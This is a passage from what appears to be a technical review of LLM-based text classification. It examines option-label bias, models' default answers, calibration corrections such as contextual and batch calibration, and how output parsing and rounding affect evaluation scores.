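Reversing the order of the codebook entries is a simpler test, since it leaves every name and definition unchanged. With the richer codebook, it changed 21% of the answers on 312 examples. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, so the reversal corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have missed the effect of order.

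Mohammadi and colleagues tested every assignment of definitions to labels. On the entailment task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct assignment and 0.74 on average with the wrong ones. Its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on posts about mental health, and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech. They take these drops as a sign that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt.

For entailment, GPT-4 seems to have mostly kept the labels' ordinary meanings, contrary to the paper's conclusion. The scores appear to use the datasets' original labels. If so, a model that fully followed the shuffled definitions would have averaged around zero or below, but GPT-4 averaged 0.74. The larger proportional drops on the other two datasets fit the paper's conclusion better.

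### Renaming the options to A and B

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) showed in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* that label names can interfere with a model's use of definitions even when nothing in the request is contradictory. They built PolicyBench, a set of artificial customer-support tickets where only the definitions contain the labelling rule and the label names give no hint of it. For example, a ticket might belong under "escalate" if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and wants a refund, and under "hold" otherwise.

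The tests covered two families of open typed decision models, LAYA and VON, which accept the same kind of request as Jev. They also included ordinary language models, tested mostly by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option's name. The table shows percent accuracy on PolicyBench, where guessing would score 50. In the last column, the option with the rule in its definition is named "hold" and the other is named "escalate".

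| Model | "Escalate" and "hold" | A and B | Names exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 74.2 | 89.3 | 83.6 |
| LAYA-EN | 79.1 | 86.9 | 53.0 |
| VON | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| LAYA-TD, name removed from input | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| VON, name added to input | 87.5 | 90.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, comparing probabilities | 78.9 | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing its answer | 93.0 | 95.1 | 79.3 |

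Renaming the options to A and B raised LAYA-TD's accuracy by 15 points, although the definitions stayed the same. Azizi and colleagues call this dependence on names option-label bias. It varies a good deal between models. LAYA-EN gained 8 points from the renaming, while a third, multilingual version of LAYA, which performed poorly throughout, gained nothing. LAYA-TD also did better when the names were swapped than when they matched their definitions. The names clearly interfered with its use of the definitions, but it was not choosing options only by the ordinary meaning of their names.

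VON gave exactly the same answers whatever the names were, because its code puts only each option's definition in the model's input and uses the name only to report the answer. LAYA's input gives each option's name, followed by a colon and its definition.

Azizi and colleagues changed this one expression in both systems without retraining anything. With the names removed from its input, LAYA received the same text for all three versions of a request, so the choice of names could no longer affect it. LAYA-TD's accuracy could still have changed, but it stayed at 89%, which shows that the model could apply the rules all along. The points it lost with the meaningful names were therefore an elicitation gap.

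The reverse change made VON sensitive to names too. On ordinary classification tasks, such as the sentiment of film reviews, VON's accuracy fell from 85% to 23% when a name contradicted its definition. Earlier researchers had found that Jev's answers change with the option names and had blamed the component that returns probabilities instead of text. These results suggest that the cause is how the software writes the options into the input, at least for the open systems. Jev's code is closed, so nobody outside TypeSafe can check whether this also explains Jev's behavior.

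The last row of the table limits how far the 15-point figure applies to chat models. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its answer in the normal way, it scored 93.0% with the meaningful names and gained only about 2 points when they were replaced with A and B. Exchanging the names still lowered its score by 14 points. A familiar but uninformative name may do much less harm when someone prompts a chat model than when a system compares option probabilities.

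Neutral names can also lower accuracy. On the ordinary classification tasks, LAYA-TD scored 84.9% with names and definitions and 85.6% with names alone. It fell to 79.7% when A and B replaced the names, since a name like "positive" is a good guide to the answer. Many annotation conventions use names that are only partly accurate. "Incitement to Violence", for example, correctly describes part of its category but leaves out the rest, so a neutral name would remove useful information along with the misleading part.

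Adding an instruction to ignore the names and go by the definitions helped very little. It raised LAYA-TD's accuracy on PolicyBench by 1.4 points.

### The two-call test

An evaluator can check whether label names affect a model's answers without labelled data or access to the model's code. Azizi and colleagues suggest asking the same question twice with identical definitions, once with the real names and once with A and B, and comparing the probabilities for each definition. Any difference means the names are affecting the answer. With VON the probabilities are identical, so the names have no influence.

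Some differences are noise. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (about 2.7%) changed. An evaluator should therefore also repeat the unchanged request and check whether renaming changes more answers than repetition does.

Agreement doesn't prove that the model has understood the definitions, because a model that cannot do the task may give the same answer to everything under both sets of names. Disagreement can help find errors, although it doesn't show which answer is right. On PolicyBench, LAYA-TD's answers under the two sets of names differed on 19% of items, and its answer under the meaningful names was wrong on 90% of those. Its accuracy was 89% on the remaining items, compared with 74% overall.

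The model's own confidence can't replace this check. On the classification tasks under normal conditions, LAYA-TD gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 81% of the time. This fell to 24% when the label names contradicted the definitions, so high-confidence answers were more likely to be wrong than low-confidence ones.

### The model's own idea of the category

If a model relies partly on its existing understanding of a word, it should do better on datasets whose definition is close to that understanding. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this on six datasets of toxic or hateful messages, each with its own definition. They asked nine models to describe the concept, with questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" They then used six sentence encoders to measure how similar each description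 was to the dataset's definition, and averaged the six results.

Across 54 model-dataset pairs, this concept fit had a partial correlation of 0.41 with zero-shot accuracy (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62), after removing average differences between datasets. It accounts for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy, so it might help in choosing a model but predicts little about any single case. Measures of how well a model could reproduce the datasets' texts from memory showed no positive relation with accuracy.

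The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt included both the correct definition and a few examples. If the models had simply adopted that definition, their earlier idea of the concept should have mattered less. But the partial correlation controls for the dataset, not the model. Stronger models may both give definitions of toxicity closer to a codebook's and label messages more accurately, without one causing the other.

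Casanova and colleagues also measured how often prompting corrects a mistake. They took the messages that a model had labelled wrongly when the prompt gave only the task's name, and retried them with definitions, examples or automatically optimised prompts. On average, this corrected 34.8% of the errors, a share they call the rescue rate. It ranged from 28% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44% for Mistral-Small-24B. The rate was highest, at 52%, for errors the model had made with 60% to 70% confidence, and was 21% for those made with confidence above 90%.

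The rescue rate doesn't count the correct answers that the same prompts turn wrong. Adding the right definition changed 11.3% of answers but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Since each message has two possible labels, about 6.5% of answers must have changed from wrong to right and about 4.8% from right to wrong. The definition therefore influenced the answers more than the small gain in accuracy suggests, but nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

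Some of the errors that remained may be label noise, which no definition can correct.

Casanova and colleagues then gave the models definitions from other datasets, and the models responded to them. Narrow definitions of hate speech, which require an attack on a group, lowered the share of messages flagged to 7 to 12 points below the true rate, while a broad definition of toxicity in gaming raised it to 13 points above. Average accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.6%. The highest accuracy came from another dataset's definition, slightly above the 82.0% with the correct one.

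The models' stated confidence stayed similar, averaging 88.1% with the right definition and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong ones. This does not necessarily mean that the models were badly calibrated, since nothing in the prompt showed which definition was right. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the confidence reflects certainty given the instructions. Evaluators therefore cannot treat high confidence as evidence that the prompt contains the right rules.

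### Is it a mistake to keep a word's ordinary meaning?

A prompt that defines "march" as a stationary gathering looks like an error. A human annotator would probably ask whether someone had mixed up the entries, and might keep using "march" in its normal sense until they got an answer. On this view, the models in the swap tests responded reasonably to conflicting instructions, and their low scores do not show that they would ignore a sound codebook.

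GPT-4's behaviour offers some support. Mohammadi and colleagues gave the model plainly false definitions for the entailment task, such as one that defined a "contradiction" as a statement that must be true if the first sentence is true. GPT-4 pointed out the inconsistency and declined to answer. It did not do this on the other three datasets, and the smaller models never did.

Azizi and colleagues concede that a request could count as under-specified if its label names and definitions disagree. They therefore base their argument on requests without any conflict, such as those used to compare meaningful names with A and B. The objection does not apply to the 15-point gain from neutral names or to the finding that reversing a codebook changes 21% of answers, because keeping a word's ordinary meaning explains neither result.

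Mishra and colleagues' audit is more exposed to it because there was no human comparison, so we don't know how many people would have followed the swapped entries. Their prompts did tell the model to read the definitions carefully, which makes the original mapping a less natural choice. Mishra and colleagues also point out that the audit tests whether a model accepts a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it can learn a new boundary for a category.

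Real annotation conventions mostly concern where a label's boundaries lie. For example, a dataset that counts praise for hate groups as incitement stretches the word without reversing its meaning. The closest evidence on such cases comes from Casanova and colleagues, whose models flagged fewer messages under narrow definitions and more under broad ones. It is reasonable to expect a model to partly adjust to a definition that stretches a familiar word. The swap tests exaggerate the problem if they are used to predict how models will handle ordinary codebooks.

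### Would a stronger model follow the definitions?

The tests that set names against definitions used fairly weak models by the standards of late 2026. The largest models had 9 billion parameters in the study by He and colleagues, 8 billion in Azizi and colleagues' and 70 billion in Mishra and colleagues'. Mohammadi and colleagues included GPT-4, and the largest model in Casanova and colleagues' study was DeepSeek-V3, from 2024. Several of these models are also poor at the tasks. Azizi and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer to nearly all PolicyBench tickets when the options were A and B, so its results on that test can't be used to compare the influence of names and definitions.

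Çelebi and Penczynski's results for GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, come closest to evidence on frontier models. GPT 5.4 gained over 30 points when given the written definitions of strategic reasoning, and once it had the full codebook, changes in formatting or wording hardly affected it. Smaller models gained less from the same text, so stronger models probably apply a detailed codebook more reliably.

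However, that study used only correct definitions, and its strategic reasoning categories had no familiar names whose usual meanings could conflict with them. Only "promise" had an everyday name, and there GPT 5.4 gained almost nothing from the definition and a great deal from examples. The model may have kept applying the meaning of "promise" it had already learned, or the written definition may have left out something the examples conveyed. Testing GPT 5.4 on the same messages with "promise" renamed to "A" would help distinguish these explanations.

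## What do models answer by default?

A model can favour one label whatever the input, and that label is its default answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a sentiment prompt with one negative and one positive film review as examples, and put "N/A" where the next review should be. Because "N/A" expresses no sentiment, the model should have given each label a probability of 50%, but it gave "Positive" 61.8%.

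Such a bias can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model tells the texts apart well. With another sentiment prompt, GPT-3 often rated negative reviews as more than 50% likely to be positive. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 68% would have brought its accuracy to 94%.

### Where the lean comes from

One explanation is that a model favours words that appeared often in its pretraining data. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topic names, a word's frequency on the web had a correlation of 0.67 with how often GPT-3 chose it.

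Newer models give less support to the idea that word frequency explains why models favour certain labels. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, all five answered "circle" to practically every query when the labels were "circle" and "square". Across the word pairs, there were 14 cases where a model collapsed onto one label in this way and the two words differed clearly in frequency. The model favoured the more common word in only 7 of them. The label a model leaned towards without any examples was a better predictor, matching the direction of the collapse in 33 of 45 cases. The lean towards certain words is therefore well established, but word frequency is at best part of the reason.

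Models split long words into several pieces, or tokens, and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models also favour some labels because of their length.

Labelled examples in the prompt also bias the answer. GPT-3 tended to repeat the most common label among the examples, and the last one. When three of four examples were positive but the last was negative, a small version of GPT-3 answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Not every model favours the last label. When Guo and Yuan alternated "true" and "false" examples in a long list, Llama-3 answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time if the list ended on "false", and 28% to 44% of the time if it ended on "true".

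There is less evidence on the order of the options themselves. Reversing a codebook changed a fifth of the answers in the tests by He and colleagues, so order matters, but that doesn't show a steady preference for the first or last option. Studies of multiple-choice questions have found such a preference, as Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) note in *Batch Calibration*. However, an apparent preference for a letter or position can be mostly a preference for the option with the more specific definition. In the first version of PolicyBench, Azizi and colleagues gave one of the two options the definition "none of the above applies", and exchanging the letters A and B changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 15 points. Once both options had a full definition, the difference fell to 3 points.

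Models may plausibly choose catch-all options such as "neutral", "other" or "none" whenever no other label clearly fits, but a general tendency to do so remains a conjecture. In the result above, the models avoided the catch-all. In the study of credit-claiming statements, overuse of the fallback category became less of a problem when the researchers rewrote its definition.

Some suspect that safety training makes models too ready to call a text harmful. Casanova and colleagues tested only models with instruction tuning, and they concede that they cannot tell intended caution from limited ability. Guo and Yuan's results count somewhat against the idea. Two base models without chat tuning, Qwen3.5-9B-Base and iLLaDA-8B-Base, answered "unsafe" to at least 97% of queries when the labels were "safe" and "unsafe". With the labels "clean" and "toxic" and eight examples, both gave fairly balanced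 answers. A third model, LLaDA, answered "safe" 35% of the time before chat tuning and 30% after it. For these models, the choice of label words mattered far more than chat tuning, though a single before-and-after comparison can't settle the question.

### Two ways to measure it

An evaluator can look for a default answer without any reference labels. Azizi and colleagues define a model's state-blindness as the share of items on which its answer is the same as its answer to an empty input:

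blindness = (1/N) Σ 1[answer(xₘ) = answer(∅)].

Here xₘ is the m-th text, ∅ is the empty input, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. A value near 1 means the text hardly affects the answer. Even a perfect model scores above 0, because the default is sometimes correct. It would score 0.5 on a test with two equally common classes, and 0.82 on DailyDialog if its answer to an empty input were "neutral".

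On PolicyBench, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same class for 98.6% of items when the options were called A and B, and its accuracy was 51%. Swapping the two letters raised its accuracy by 32 points, to about 84%, and calling the options "alpha" and "beta" gave 75%. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the model was not capable of the task, but these results suggest that it could apply the rules much of the time and that its default answer had hidden this.

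The other measure, prediction bias, does need reference labels. It is the share of texts the model gives a label minus the share that have that label in the reference set, or (aᵢ − nᵢ)/N in the notation used for F1. Jev's count for "Incitement to Violence" was 65 posts too low out of 900, a prediction bias of −7.2 percentage points. A prediction bias of zero doesn't prove that a model is accurate, since a model that got every review wrong on a balanced test set of positive and negative reviews would also score zero.

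A model may show a large bias because it applies a narrower or wider definition than the annotators did, as was probably the case with Jev. A large bias therefore doesn't prove that the model has a default answer.

### Dividing out the default

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt.

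1. Keep the prompt as it is, but replace the text with an empty input such as "N/A".
2. Read off the probability of each label and scale these so that they add up to 1.
3. For each real text, divide the probability of each label by its probability from step 2.
4. Scale the results to add up to 1, and choose the largest.

Suppose a model labels the line "You left the door open again" as neutral, anger or joy. The numbers below are invented.

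| Label | Empty input | This line | Line divided by empty | Scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Anger | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

Without the correction, the model answers "neutral". But compared with giving the model no text, the line made "neutral" slightly less likely and "anger" nearly twice as likely, so the corrected answer is "anger".

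Zhao, Wallace and colleagues averaged the model's answer probabilities over three kinds of empty input and used the averages to correct its predictions. The correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points, and scores varied less from one prompt to another.

The method assumes that an empty input is neutral between the labels, which is often false when a task compares two texts. If the task is to label whether a sentence answers a question, and both are replaced with "N/A", the two texts match. Zhou and colleagues found that this pushed the model towards "entailment", so the correction introduced a new bias. Replacing "N/A" with random words also failed on this task.

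Their alternative, batch calibration, uses the test texts themselves. It averages each label's probability over a batch of M unlabelled texts,

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σ p(y | xₘ),

and then divides by this average instead of by the answer to an empty input. It costs no extra queries, but it makes each answer depend on the other texts in the batch. If the line about the door came in a batch of mostly angry lines, the averages might be 0.45 for neutral, 0.45 for anger and 0.10 for joy. Dividing by these gives 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the answer goes back to "neutral". The correction cannot tell a model that overuses a label from a batch in which the label is common.

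### When the corrections fail

Guo and Yuan applied contextual calibration and batch calibration to 45 cases in which a model had collapsed onto one label. Contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration made the model use both labels about equally in all 45, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the probabilities contained no information about the text, so no correction could recover the right labels. Their test sets had equal numbers of each class, which is the most favourable setting for batch calibration. On MELD, where nearly half the lines are neutral, it would tend to make the model choose neutral too rarely.

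*TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) had models label short extracts from computer logs as normal or anomalous, using equal numbers of each. Even with balanced data, neither method tested consistently improved the balance of answers across different kinds of prompt.

Azizi and colleagues tried contextual calibration on PolicyBench, dividing each option's probability by the probability the model gives it when the ticket is removed. With the meaningful option names, this raised Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 86.3% and LAYA-TD from 74.2% to 78.1%, but lowered VON from 85.2% to 50.0%, which is chance. The option definitions stay in the prompt when the ticket is removed, and VON's preferences between them help it find the answer, so the division removed useful information.

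They advise using the correction only on models whose answers change when the options are renamed. LAYA-EN is such a model, but the correction still lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to 71.6%. An evaluator would therefore need some labelled examples to know whether the correction had helped.

Most calibration methods are designed for single-token labels, so they handle longer labels such as "Incitement to Violence" badly. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version that uses the probability of the whole label. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses prompts that contain different examples for every text. The model's default answer can then change from one text to the next, and a single fixed correction can miss this.

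### Fitting the correction to labelled examples

With labelled data, an evaluator can fit the correction directly. The model then chooses the label with the largest value of

log p(y | x) + b(y),

where b(y) is a fixed bias for each label. The biases that give the best results on the labelled examples then apply unchanged to every new text. Šuppa and Kopčan did this for Jev with 400 examples per dataset.

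| Test set | Prompt only | With fitted biases | Published method | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES (order of events) | 72.3 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 68% |
| HateXplain | 55.6 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 50% |
| Implicit Hate | 41.9 | 50.3 | 60.0 | 46% |
| TB-Dense (order of events) | 54.3 | 60.0 | 68.6 | 40% |
| LifeTox | 78.4 | 82.6 | 96.5 | 23% |
| INLI (what a text implies) | 76.8 | 78.0 | 92.4 | 8% |
| EZ-STANCE A | 60.7 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 6% |
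| Latent Hate | 58.0 | 57.7 | 69.0 | −3% |

Calibration closed a median 23% of the gap across the 13 configurations tested. It closed a similar share for the other models, with medians between 18% and 35%. More labels would probably not have helped much, since the median for Jev was already 22% with 100 examples.

On MATRES, fitting a fixed bias for each label did as well as the full search for better questions, which scored 79.4. Most of Jev's shortfall there came from how readily it gave each label. On INLI and EZ-STANCE A, the fitted biases hardly reduced the errors, so those errors must depend much more on the individual text.

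### Neutral answers, hate speech and rating scales

*Uncovering the Causes of Emotions in Software Developer Communication Using Zero-shot LLMs* (Imran, Chatterjee and Damevski, 2023) found that GPT-4 overused "neutral", giving that answer to 269 comments from the software site GitHub, 67% of the test set. In the full dataset, only about 11% of comments have no emotion, assuming no comment has more than one emotion. The prediction bias would then be about +56 points.

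I doubt that this was purely a default. The prompt was to name the emotion that the comment aroused in the reader, whereas the dataset records the emotions that comments convey. The prompt listed just six emotions. One comment calls an on-screen keyboard "really annoying", and the annotators counted annoyance as anger, but the prompt didn't include this rule. Without it, a model could reasonably label such a mild complaint as something other than anger.

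More recent results show the opposite. The four models that Ben Khalifa and colleagues ran on DailyDialog in 2026 assigned an emotion to many lines that the annotators had labelled neutral. Whether models overuse or underuse the neutral label depends on the dataset and the prompt.

In stance detection, Šuppa and Kopčan attribute part of Jev's shortfall on EZ-STANCE to what the dataset's annotators meant by "neutral". Their search for better questions produced three versions that state the dataset's conventions, including when to answer "neutral". Adding the convention sentences from two of these versions to the original question raised the score by almost 9 points. The sentences from the third added only about 1 point, as did fitted biases, which change how often Jev answers "neutral".

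Whether models apply the hate speech label too often or too rarely seems to depend heavily on the definition. Casanova and colleagues' models flagged more messages under broad definitions and fewer under narrow ones, and Jev gave the incitement label too rarely. A fixed tendency to apply the hate speech label too often would not produce this pattern.

On rating scales, a model can default to part of the range, for example by giving nearly every essay a middling score. Šuppa and Kopčan cite a 2026 finding by Gao and colleagues that Jev compresses ordinal scales, and suggest that this may matter for DREsS, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 5. Performance on DREsS is measured with a form of kappa, multiplied by 100, that penalises large misses more than small ones.

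Fitting new cutoffs between the scores stretches or shifts the scale without changing the order in which Jev ranks the essays. For language quality, this raised Jev's agreement with the instructors from 4 to 36, compared with 59 for the published method. For content and organisation, agreement rose by only about 7 points each, and Jev stayed more than 30 points behind the published method. Compression may explain a good part of the failure on language, although the new cutoffs would also correct scores that were too high or too low.

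### Better scores without better reading

Matching the label frequencies of a test set can raise a model's score even if the model ignores the text. A model that picks one of MELD's seven emotions uniformly at random will be right about 14% of the time. If it still ignores the lines but guesses each label as often as the annotators used it, its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares, which is 29%. Macro-F1 rises only from about 0.12 to 0.14.

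Biases fitted on labelled examples can produce some of the same gain, because the examples show how common each label is. Fitting can also uncover a real ability hidden by the model's lean toward some labels, as the 68% cutoff would have done for GPT-3. Jev's 5.7-point gain on TB-Dense could include both effects, and the score alone doesn't separate them.

A test set with equally common classes helps to tell a failure to elicit an ability from a lack of it. With two labels, a constant answer and a coin toss both score 50% on such a set, so balancing the answers doesn't raise the score by itself. Guo and Yuan's models recovered their accuracy in 36 of 45 cases, so in those cases the information must already have been in their probabilities.

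With two labels, an evaluator can also calculate the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the texts. A fixed bias shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. If the AUC was already high, the model could tell the classes apart but had the wrong cutoff. If it was near 0.5, any gain in accuracy came from the label frequencies.

Using label frequencies is legitimate when future texts will have the same mix of labels, and a person who knew the mix would use it too. But the gain doesn't carry over to a different mix. For example, biases fitted to MELD would probably make a model answer "neutral" too often on EmoryNLP, where that label is much less common.

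## How much do output rules cost?

A prompted model can choose the right label and still be marked wrong because of how the evaluator turns its output into an answer. There are three common methods for doing this, which Azizi and colleagues call readouts, and each can miss a correct judgment in a different way.

### Three ways to get a label out of a model

The most common method is to let the model write freely and have a program search the text for a label. Suppose the reference label is joy and the model has recognised the speaker's joy.

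| What the model writes | Why a simple parser scores it as wrong |
|---|---|
| "Happiness" | The word is not on the list |
| "This isn't anger, it's joy" | The parser takes the first label it finds, which is anger |
| "joy", inside a Markdown code block | The parser expects bare JSON (a standard data format) and rejects the block |
| Several sentences of reasoning | The output reaches its length limit before the label appears |
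| A refusal, because the text is offensive | There is no label to find, whatever the model could have answered |

The second method restricts generation. Before each token (a word or part of one), the software gives zero probability to every token that could not continue a valid label. It then divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

Restricting the output to listed labels guarantees a valid label but can hide a correct judgment. Suppose a model gives "happiness" a probability of 0.60, "neutral" 0.25 and "joy" 0.15, and "happiness" is not on the list. The two listed labels total 0.40, so rescaling raises "neutral" to 0.625 and "joy" to 0.375, and the model answers "neutral". This looks like an ordinary misjudgment, but a parser with a list of synonyms would have accepted "happiness" as "joy". Restricting the output from the first token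 also prevents the model from writing out its reasoning before the label and forces it to give an ambiguous text a single label.

Not every model offers this option. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) restricted the output of open models to a list of allowed labels. For GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash, it used a setting that enforces JSON but allows any label inside it, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it relied on instructions alone. Only these three models could therefore produce an invalid label.

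In the third method, the evaluator calculates each label's probability as a continuation of the prompt and picks the most probable label, so the model generates no text. Many labels consist of several tokens, and the result can depend on how the evaluator combines the tokens' probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| Label | Token probabilities | Whole label | Average per token | First token |
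|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Incitement to violence | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The average is a geometric mean, which is equivalent to dividing the label's log-probability by its number of tokens. Evaluators use it so that long labels don't score lower merely because they multiply more probabilities together. Here it overcorrects, because the two words after "incitement" are almost certain. They raise the long label's average enough for it to win, even though the model gives it less than a quarter of the shorter label's probability.

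Using only the first token avoids this problem, but the label it selects can differ from the answer the model would have written. A chat model might give "The" 90% of the first-token probability and go on to write that the speaker sounds joyful. If "neutral" has 6% and "joy" 3%, the evaluator records "neutral".

Azizi and colleagues compared these readouts on Qwen2.5 models. Averaging over the whole label and using only the first token gave the same results within the margin of error, but the option names were short, so this is weak evidence about longer labels. Written answers gave different results from both, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In the first version of PolicyBench, with the names "escalate" and "hold" exchanged, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.1% with compared probabilities and 84.9% with written answers. In the corrected version, comparing probabilities did slightly better.

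Comparing probabilities can work well with a strong model. Šuppa and Kopčan used this method on Qwen3.8-27B, with questions optimised for Jev. Qwen scored a median of only 1.7 points below Clef, the decision model that Cloudflare built from it.

### How often is there no valid answer?

How often a parser fails to match an answer to a label depends heavily on the model. Mishra and colleagues counted these failures in the audit where they moved definitions to different labels. The table shows the failures as percentages of 200 documents per dataset.

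| Texts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8 labels) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manifestos (49 labels) | 8.5 | 0.5 | 43.5 | 0.0 |

With ordinary prompts, Mistral's rate ranged from 0% to 16.4%. The highest rate came from a manifesto prompt that contained eight labelled examples but no list of the 49 labels, so for any category not in the examples, the model had to generate a name it hadn't been given. Adding the list reduced the rate to 4.7%.

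Mishra and colleagues then restricted generation to valid labels. For the prompt with 16.4% invalid answers, this removed all of them but lowered weighted F1 by only 0.2 points. Some invalid answers may therefore come from texts the model could not classify, so we can't assume that most are correct judgments in the wrong form.

Across all prompts for Mistral and Llama-3.3-70B, restriction changed weighted F1 by between −2.8 and +4.0 points. Both extremes came from Llama, which gave no invalid answers in the audit, so the effect can't come only from fixing invalid answers. Mishra and colleagues note that restriction can also change answers that would have been valid anyway. One possible reason is that their prompt showed answers beginning with "Label:", and a model may choose differently if the software makes it start with the label itself.

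Invalid answers are still a problem for some recent models. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave no readable label for 15.1% of social media posts. The study scored these as wrong, and Luna's macro-F1 of 0.667 was the lowest of any condition tested. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a valid label every time with the same prompt. Luna's weakest class was suicidal ideation, with an F1 of 0.45. Refusals or offers of help might explain some of that low score, but the study attributes the unreadable answers to a general weakness in following instructions.

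*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) studied structured output more generally. It asked nine models for data in a prescribed form and classified 1,126 failures. Markdown wrapping accounted for 60.5% of them, and values outside an allowed list for only 0.7%. A parser that strips the wrapping would recover many of these answers without changing the model or prompt.

### From 0 to 53 on clinical messages

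In one recent study, a new prompt seems to have restored a lost ability. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) had language models analyse messages between patients and clinicians. For each relevant passage, a model had to give one of nine codes, such as giving information or shared decision-making, then a more specific sub-code and the supporting words from the message. With the new prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's F1 for codes rose from 0.00 to 52.84.

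Both prompts define the codes and ask for JSON, so the change was not from free text to structured output. The new prompt also made several other changes:

- It divides the instructions into tagged sections.
- It adds rules for codes that are easy to confuse, taken from disagreements between the annotators.
- It states which codes apply when a patient is writing and which when a clinician is.
- It sets out four steps of reasoning and a checklist to go through before answering.
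- It gives stricter rules for copying the supporting words and for the form of the JSON.

Fodeh and colleagues describe the original zero as a complete semantic collapse. Their own results make that unlikely.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Supporting words F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, no example | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.65 |
| Old prompt, one example | 51.08 | 24.66 | 36.42 |
| New prompt, no example | 52.84 | 38.26 | 65.69 |
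| New prompt, one example | 54.96 | 38.60 | 58.96 |

With the old prompt and no example, the model found many of the right passages but scored exactly zero on the codes. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 27.60 under the same conditions. Adding a single example to the larger model's prompt, and none of the new rules, raised its code score to 51.08. These results suggest that the larger model's original codes were in a form the scorer did not recognise.

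The answer template in the old prompt may be a cause, because it shows the code as "<Identified Code>_1". A model that copied the "_1" would produce a code name that isn't on the list. The supporting words could still count, because the scorer accepts a passage that contains the reference passage plus extra text. Checking this would require the raw answers.

The new rules do seem to have helped with the finer distinctions. With one example in each prompt, they added about 4 points for codes but 14 for sub-codes. (The published scores for the old prompt with two examples are identical to those with none, for all four Llama models, so they are probably a copying error.)

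The zero also inflates the average gain. Fodeh and colleagues report that the new prompt, without examples, raised code F1 by an average of 15.9 points across four Llama models. Without the model that scored zero, the average gain was 3.6 points, and the smallest model got worse.

### A zero caused by rounding

The form of a probability can affect a score as much as the form of a label. One task used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of a single one, on CLINC150, the dataset of customer requests mentioned earlier. Jev scored 0 on this task, although its first choice was right 92.6% of the time.

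1. The method looks at labelled requests and notes the probability the model gave to the correct intent in each.
2. It sets a cutoff low enough that the correct intent passes on at least 99% of these requests.
3. For each new request, it keeps every intent that passes the cutoff.
4. The score is the share of new requests left with exactly one intent.

Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so when it was confidently wrong, it could give the correct intent 0.00. Šuppa and Kopčan found that this happened on 1.8% of the labelled requests. The method allowed the correct intent to be left out on only 1%, so the cutoff had to fall to zero, and every intent then passed on every request.

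Microsoft's decision model, which does not round to two decimals, narrowed the set to a single intent on 84.9% of the same requests. Finer probabilities let a cutoff separate an intent at 0.004 from one at 0.00001, which would both round to 0.00. But rounding doesn't always explain why a set stays large. On two similar datasets, Jev's sets also contained every intent, but Microsoft's model rarely narrowed its own sets to one intent either.

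Rounding can also interfere with the fitted biases described in the previous section. If a label's probability is rounded to 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no finite bias can make the model choose that label.

### Does structured output harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats can lower scores on reasoning tasks but may help with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better on DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis dataset, when it had to answer in JSON. This may be because the format limits the possible answers and prevents parsing errors. Later that year, dottxt, which makes software for restricting output, replied that the study had unfairly compared answers with and without strict formats.

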